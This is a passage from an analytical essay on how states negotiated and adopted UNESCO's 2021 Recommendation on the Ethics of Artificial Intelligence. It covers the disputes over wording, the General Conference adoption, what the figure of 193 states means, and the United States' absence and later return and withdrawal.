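The change from an "obligation" to a "responsibility" of solidarity seems to have been part of a more general removal of the language of legal duty. The wording on what governments should do for their own rural areas was softened in the same paragraph, which eased the demands on poor governments as well as rich ones. The change to the solidarity sentence may still have helped rich countries. Neither word creates a legal claim, but "obligation" suggests a debt, and poorer countries could have quoted it in later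 talks about funding or access to technology. The sentence kept its purpose, including its hope for "a fairer world order".

### What to ask of companies

Finally, the delegates discussed how strongly to call on business. In September 2020, the experts had asked states to "ensure assumption of responsibilities by all stakeholders, including private sector companies". Under the June text, states should "engage" them so that they "play their respective roles". This is a weaker demand because a company can interpret its role in its own favour.

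Geingos wrote that delegates agreed not to soften the text too much because it was non-binding and the previous sentence already contained "on a voluntary basis", a phrase Russia had secured. Russia entered another reservation about the difficulty of implementing parts of the Recommendation.

The advice on monopolies also changed. The experts had wanted governments to "regulate and intervene if such monopolies exist", but the aim in the June text is to prevent the "abuse of dominant market positions". That is closer to ordinary competition law, which lets a company dominate a market as long as it does not abuse its position. But companies acquired some new duties. They should help assess the environmental impact of AI, and companies from countries with ethical standards should follow those standards when they export AI to countries that have none.

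Singapore's worry about who would receive code and datasets was also partly about companies. It argued that such a general requirement could infringe privacy and intellectual property and compromise cybersecurity. A company takes a much smaller risk by letting a regulator inspect its code in confidence than by publishing it. The June wording is also slightly broader than the experts' version, which referred to "specific code or datasets". Earlier in the same paragraph, transparency means giving appropriate information to "the respective addressees". This answers part of the objection but doesn't specify who those addressees are, and naming a regulator or court would have helped.

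Iran, by contrast, wanted to say more about foreign companies. It proposed adding "with extra-territorial impacts" after "the private sector" in paragraph 61, which calls on various sectors to respect human rights. The majority objected that this would exclude companies without such impacts, and noted that paragraph 120 already covered the concern. But they accepted "extra-territorial impact" in paragraph 38, on transparency. The results differed because paragraph 38 covers AI systems "including those with extra-territorial impact", which adds an example without excluding purely domestic systems.

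### Iran's campaign against sanctions

Iran's longest campaign was against "unilateral coercive measures", a diplomatic term for sanctions that one country or a group of countries imposes without the authority of the UN Security Council. Such sanctions can affect AI by, for example, preventing a university in a sanctioned country from buying advanced chips or renting computing power from a foreign company, even for medical research.

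During the consultations, a few states proposed wording to protect countries against sanctions. The majority replied that they were a matter of international law and security, outside the mandate of UNESCO and the Recommendation, and the proposals failed.

Iran tried again in June, asking for references in two passages of the preamble and further additions after a third passage and after paragraph 80. Paragraph 80 was a good choice because it asks states to contribute expertise, funding, data and infrastructure to AI for development, and sanctions can prohibit those contributions. A few states supported Iran, but most remained firmly opposed.

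The objection about UNESCO's mandate was not entirely convincing. Scientific cooperation is part of UNESCO's work, and the draft also gave advice on taxation, employment and health care, where GPD had complained of overlap with other international bodies. But a reference to sanctions, unlike advice on retraining workers, would have required UNESCO to take sides between its members, and the Recommendation could have lost the support of states that impose sanctions.

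As a compromise, delegates added "including through multilateralism" to a preamble passage on global cooperation and solidarity. Multilateralism means states act together under common rules, so Iran could read the phrase as a criticism of unilateral sanctions. A government that imposes sanctions could read it as ordinary support for the UN, and could also coordinate its sanctions with allies and call them multilateral.

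Another change to the same passage was less useful to Iran. The September 2020 version contained a warning against AI strategies "guided only by national and commercial interests and economic competition", which a sanctioned country could have quoted against its opponents. By June, a call for national strategies "guided by ethical principles" had replaced that warning.

Iran was not satisfied with the substitute and had Geingos record its view that the Recommendation should mention unilateral coercive measures because they harm development and hinder cooperation on AI in the countries they target. Such countries can still cite the June preamble, which says that "no country and no one should be left behind" and mentions "fair access to AI technologies". The experts had written only that "no one" should be left behind.

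### Development and the UN Charter

Iran gained more when its requests were harder to oppose. Iran and others wanted an explicit reference to the right to development, which the UN General Assembly recognised as a human right in a 1986 declaration. They argued that AI directly affects development and that the reference was particularly important for developing countries.

Delegates disagreed mostly about where to put the right to development. They added "development" to two passages of the preamble and included the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development in a list of international documents. The right appears only in that declaration's title, and none of the numbered paragraphs mentions it. A developing country can cite the reference in another negotiation, but the reference gives it no specific promise of money or technology.

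The dispute over the UN Charter took longer to settle. Iran asked for references to it in several paragraphs that mentioned international law, and the majority replied that international law already included the Charter. Iran pressed strongly, and a reference was added to paragraph 9 after the April session. In June, Iran asked for another in paragraph 141, the Recommendation's final paragraph. The others thought this was the wrong place, but agreed to a separate passage in the preamble: "Guided by the purposes and principles of the Charter of the United Nations".

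The majority was right that this added little legally. It probably appealed to Iran because the Charter protects the sovereign equality of states and limits intervention in their domestic affairs. But the Charter also commits the UN to promoting human rights, so governments that cared more about those had no reason to oppose the addition.

### Natorski's explanation of the compromise

In a 2024 article in *Democratization*, Michal Natorski, a political scientist at Maastricht University, tries to explain how states with such different preferences agreed. He describes a range of "liberal" and "sovereignist" positions. Broadly, liberal states put more weight on individual rights and common international rules, while sovereignist states put more weight on each government's freedom to decide for itself. Natorski builds on the work of Luc Boltanski, a French sociologist who studied how people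 in disputes appeal to different ideas of the common good.

Natorski attributes the agreement to two kinds of compromise. "Structural normative hybridity" is, roughly, a mixture of norms from different political outlooks in the same framework. "Situated normative ambiguity" arises in a particular debate, when delegates choose words that each side can interpret in its own way. He calls the resulting agreements "fragile", which makes sense if states have agreed on the wording but not on the principle behind it.

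The treatment of data is a good example of hybridity, since a sovereignist government can cite the paragraph on regulating data in its territory and a liberal one can cite the passage on individuals' control. The reference to the Charter is also hybrid, because the Charter itself combines sovereignty and human rights. "Including through multilateralism" is the best example of ambiguity in these disputes, though Iran's recorded concern shows that an ambiguous phrase does not always satisfy the state it is meant for.

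Neither idea explains the outcomes on open data and whistle-blowers very well, because in both cases the majority kept fairly clear wording and the minority lost. Russia and Iran probably let the text through because they could record their concerns and nobody could force them to follow the Recommendation. The phrase "on a voluntary basis" is also unambiguous, and it passed because most delegations thought the Recommendation was already voluntary.

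The two political labels also fit some disputes better than others. Iran wanted more in the text about the duties of multinational companies, while Singapore worried about intellectual property and cybersecurity. The states that opposed harmonising legal norms protected their freedom to legislate, but they also argued that variety allows improvement, which a liberal could easily argue too.

In his 2025 chapter, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating non-binding commitments and carrying them out, even when companies and civil society take part. The UNESCO meetings mostly support this. In June, an association of university teachers, attending as an observer, asked for direct support for teachers who use AI. The approved paragraph says AI should "empower students and teachers",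 but the experts had already written that in September 2020.

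## What adoption by 193 states meant and where the United States stood

The draft that delegates approved in June went to the 41st session of the General Conference, held in Paris from 9 to 24 November 2021. Member states considered it first in a commission (a committee in which every member may sit) and then in the plenary, which made the formal decision.

### The General Conference in November 2021

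The commission for social and human sciences met from 15 to 17 November. *第41回ユネスコ総会（結果報告）* (2022), by Japan's education ministry (文部科学省), reports that 68 countries spoke on the AI text, compared with 49 on a recommendation about open science. Nearly all of the 68 welcomed the AI text. Many saw it as a way to narrow the digital divide between rich and poor countries, and some asked for quick implementation and continued support for Africa. Japan mentioned its funding of the drafting and its plans to help African countries and small island states.

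The remaining disagreement was about the resolution, the separate document by which the General Conference adopts a recommendation. Russia asked for and got wording to show that UNESCO's recommendations are not legally binding, which changed nothing of substance. Russia had the same worry about a resolution on education at that session, and had "urges" changed to "invites" in it, although France, Lithuania, Belgium and others argued against weakening the declaration in question.

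The General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on Open Science*, by UNESCO (2021), on the same day as the AI recommendation. The sentence asking states to apply it is almost identical to the one in the AI text, but lacks the phrase "on a voluntary basis", which Russia had won in June. The two texts have the same legal force, so the delegates who had called the phrase unnecessary were right about the law.

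A UNESCO brochure (2023) says the Recommendation was adopted "by acclamation", which means that delegates applauded instead of voting, while UNESCO's *Reflections on the Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says "by consensus". Both can be true, because delegates can applaud a text that nobody opposes. Computer Weekly's word, "unanimously", is more misleading, since it suggests that 193 governments each voted yes. There was probably no vote, because the education ministry recorded that Azoulay won her second term by a majority earlier in the session, and it would presumably have mentioned a vote on AI too.

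Governments adopted the June text almost word for word. In the preamble and the first 131 of the 141 paragraphs, editors filled in the dates of the session and tidied the grammar and punctuation. One correction slightly changed the meaning of paragraph 107. Under the June version, states should "cooperate with" researchers and companies that develop AI ethically, whereas under the adopted version they should promote "cooperation with" them. The editors also put "ethical impact assessment" in lower case in paragraph 4 but left the capitals in paragraph 49, where Russia had objected to them.

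### The date of adoption

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021, the date given in the Recommendation's text. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, an older web page, gives 24 November, the day the session closed. The mistake is understandable because a UNESCO press release, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *UNESCO's General Conference Reaches Global Agreements on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), described the session as ending "with the adoption of key agreements".

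Computer Weekly and ASIL, the American Society of International Law, date the adoption to 25 November, the day Azoulay presented the text to journalists in Paris. Saudi Gazette's *UNESCO member states adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) puts the adoption on Tuesday, 23 November, and the presentation on Thursday.

### What the figure 193 measures

The 193 states were UNESCO's entire membership in November 2021. Far fewer took an active part in any stage for which participation figures exist.

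| Stage | Countries taking part | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on the September 2020 draft | 48 | 25% |
| Formal meetings in April and June 2021 | 102 | 53% |
| Intersessional consultations | 70 | 36% |
| Debate at the General Conference | 68 | 35% |

A government that stayed away may still have liked the text. Small states often can't spare an expert for weeks of drafting, and some may have trusted others in their region to speak for them. But under consensus, a silent or absent delegation affects the result in the same way as one that speaks in favour. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the General Conference adopted the Recommendation without a vote when UNESCO had 193 members than to say that 193 states adopted it.

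Dumitriu's *Ethics and AI* calls the Recommendation "applicable to all its 194 member states". The number is 194 rather than 193 because the United States had since rejoined UNESCO. "Applicable" is a better word than "adopted by", because it describes whom the text addresses without implying that each state chose it.

Adoption alone therefore shows only that a government did not object strongly enough to force a vote. To find out whether it supported a particular sentence, one would need to look at its written comments, its speeches or what it did at home afterwards. Recorded concerns are useful evidence, but they do not amount to rejection. Russia recorded more concerns than almost any other state, yet in October 2023 MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, held a conference on national experience in implementing the Recommendation, with support from Russia's commission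 for UNESCO. Pankova (2023) reviews the conference in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*. The conference is evidence of official interest, but it does not show that Russia complied with the Recommendation.

### The surveillance objection

Journalists soon noticed the hardest case, the member states known for mass surveillance. IPS pointed out that this surveillance often targeted minorities and dissidents, including writers and artists, but it did not name any countries.

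Computer Weekly did name some, citing a 2021 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that the governments of Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Sudan were using new digital technologies to spy on citizens illegally. The problem was not limited to authoritarian states. Computer Weekly also mentioned that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had unlawfully analysed phone, internet and email records under a secret deal with its American counterpart.

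The same article overstated China's commitment when it described the Recommendation as China's first agreement in an international forum to end pervasive AI-powered mass surveillance. China did not block the sentence on such surveillance, but it did not undertake to end any programme.

A government with a large surveillance programme could have let the sentence pass because it agreed with it, considered its own programme lawful and targeted, or expected no consequences. Asking to delete the words "mass surveillance" would also have come close to admitting that it had something to protect. The adoption doesn't show which of these reasons applied to China, Egypt or the United Kingdom.

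UNESCO officials acknowledged that there had been "difficult conversations" before the text was agreed. When journalists asked about the future of a non-binding agreement, they said member states realised the world "needs" it and that it was a step in the right direction. Azoulay recalled that many people had thought common ground would be extremely hard or impossible to find, and she called the result an "important victory for multilateralism".

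This doesn't answer whether those states meant what they adopted. A better reply would have been that a norm against surveillance is most useful where surveillance happens. A Kenyan or British campaigner can now quote the sentence to a government that did not block it, which would be impossible if UNESCO had limited the agreement to states with clean records. But the government can also cite the adoption as proof of its good intentions, and the Recommendation provides no court or inspector to decide between them.

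### Why the United States was only an observer

The United States was not one of the 193. Its dispute with UNESCO began in 2011, when the General Conference admitted Palestine as a member. American laws from the 1990s prohibit funding for UN agencies that do this, so the United States stopped paying its dues, and in 2013 it lost its General Conference vote over the arrears. In October 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would leave, citing the arrears, the need for reform and what it called anti-Israel bias. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so US membership ended on 31 December 2018. Israel left at the same time, reducing the membership from 195 to 193.

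The United States had said it wanted to stay involved as an observer. It attended the 2021 meetings in that role, so it could speak but not block a consensus. According to UNESCO's report of the meetings, the invitation to submit amendments in May 2021 went to member states.

Geingos mentions no American statement in that report. This is weak evidence that there was none, since she left most speakers unnamed, although she did record a statement by another observer, the association of university teachers. The United States probably did not speak in the General Conference's debate on the text either. When the education ministry listed the speakers on three other items, it counted observers separately from countries, and it listed no observers for the AI item.

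It is also unknown whether the United States sent written comments on the September 2020 draft. Two observers did, and they may have been the two non-member states at the 2021 meetings, the United States and the Holy See. But most of the observers at those meetings were not states, and any of these bodies could also have sent comments.

Unlike the 193 states that adopted the Recommendation, the United States had no part in the decision, and the Recommendation was not addressed to it. Computer Weekly called the United States "not a signatory", but no country was a signatory.

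### Whether the American absence mattered

UNESCO's own officials gave the main reason to think that the absence of the United States mattered. In *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a presentation given six months after the adoption, Squicciarini (2022) said that groups in the United States and China file and receive the large majority of AI patents. Ramos wrote in UNESCO's brochure that AI business models are concentrated in a few countries and "a handful of firms". Most of the Recommendation's policy advice is for governments, which are supposed to make companies assess and correct their systems. The United States government, which has the most direct power over many of the leading companies, had not been asked to do any of this. Ramos's claim in the same brochure that the text "clearly signals the end" of self-regulation therefore looks optimistic.

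American officials also came to think that staying out of UNESCO put the United States at a disadvantage. When the Biden administration decided to return in 2023, they argued that China was gaining influence in UNESCO over standards for AI and technology education. They were defending a decision, so their argument is not neutral evidence, but it does show that they thought such standards were worth shaping.

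There are also good reasons to think the absence of the United States mattered less. Membership would not have obliged it to follow the Recommendation. China was a member, and there is little sign that this made the text more effective there. American companies also have to obey the law wherever they operate, so a member state that wrote the Recommendation into law could apply it to an American firm without Washington's consent. The European Union was already working on binding rules of this kind. The United States had also backed the AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

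The effect of the United States' absence on the wording is harder to judge. A member that large could probably have won some changes, given what Russia and Iran achieved. It might have joined Singapore in raising concerns about disclosing code, or resisted the sentence on mass surveillance, which would have been awkward for its intelligence agencies. These are guesses, however. If it had remained a member without paying its dues, it could have negotiated but not voted in November. That might not have mattered much, since the meetings made decisions by consensus.

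The absence of the United States probably affected what happened after the adoption more than it affected the text. UNESCO could ask 193 governments to report on what they had done about AI companies, but it had no right to ask the same of the United States, where many of those companies were based.

### The return in 2023 and the second withdrawal

When the United States rejoined in July 2023, the Recommendation applied to it as to any other member, without any further step. The one-year deadline for submitting the text to national authorities had passed in November 2022, so it is doubtful whether that duty ever applied to the United States. The duty to report to UNESCO is ongoing and came with membership.

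On 22 July 2025 the State Department announced that the United States would withdraw from UNESCO again. It accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too much on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it objected again to the admission of Palestine. It did not mention the Recommendation, although under paragraph 9, AI values and principles should be in line with those goals. By the same rule as in 2017, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, so the United States is still a member in early December 2026.

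When the United States leaves UNESCO, its duty to report will end and the Recommendation will no longer be addressed to it. It will have no ratification to cancel, because states do not ratify recommendations. By contrast, it stayed a party to the World Heritage Convention, a 1972 UNESCO treaty, throughout its years outside the organisation because it had ratified that treaty separately. American agencies and companies can still use the Recommendation, as they could in 2021, and the other member states can still apply its advice to American companies operating in their territory.
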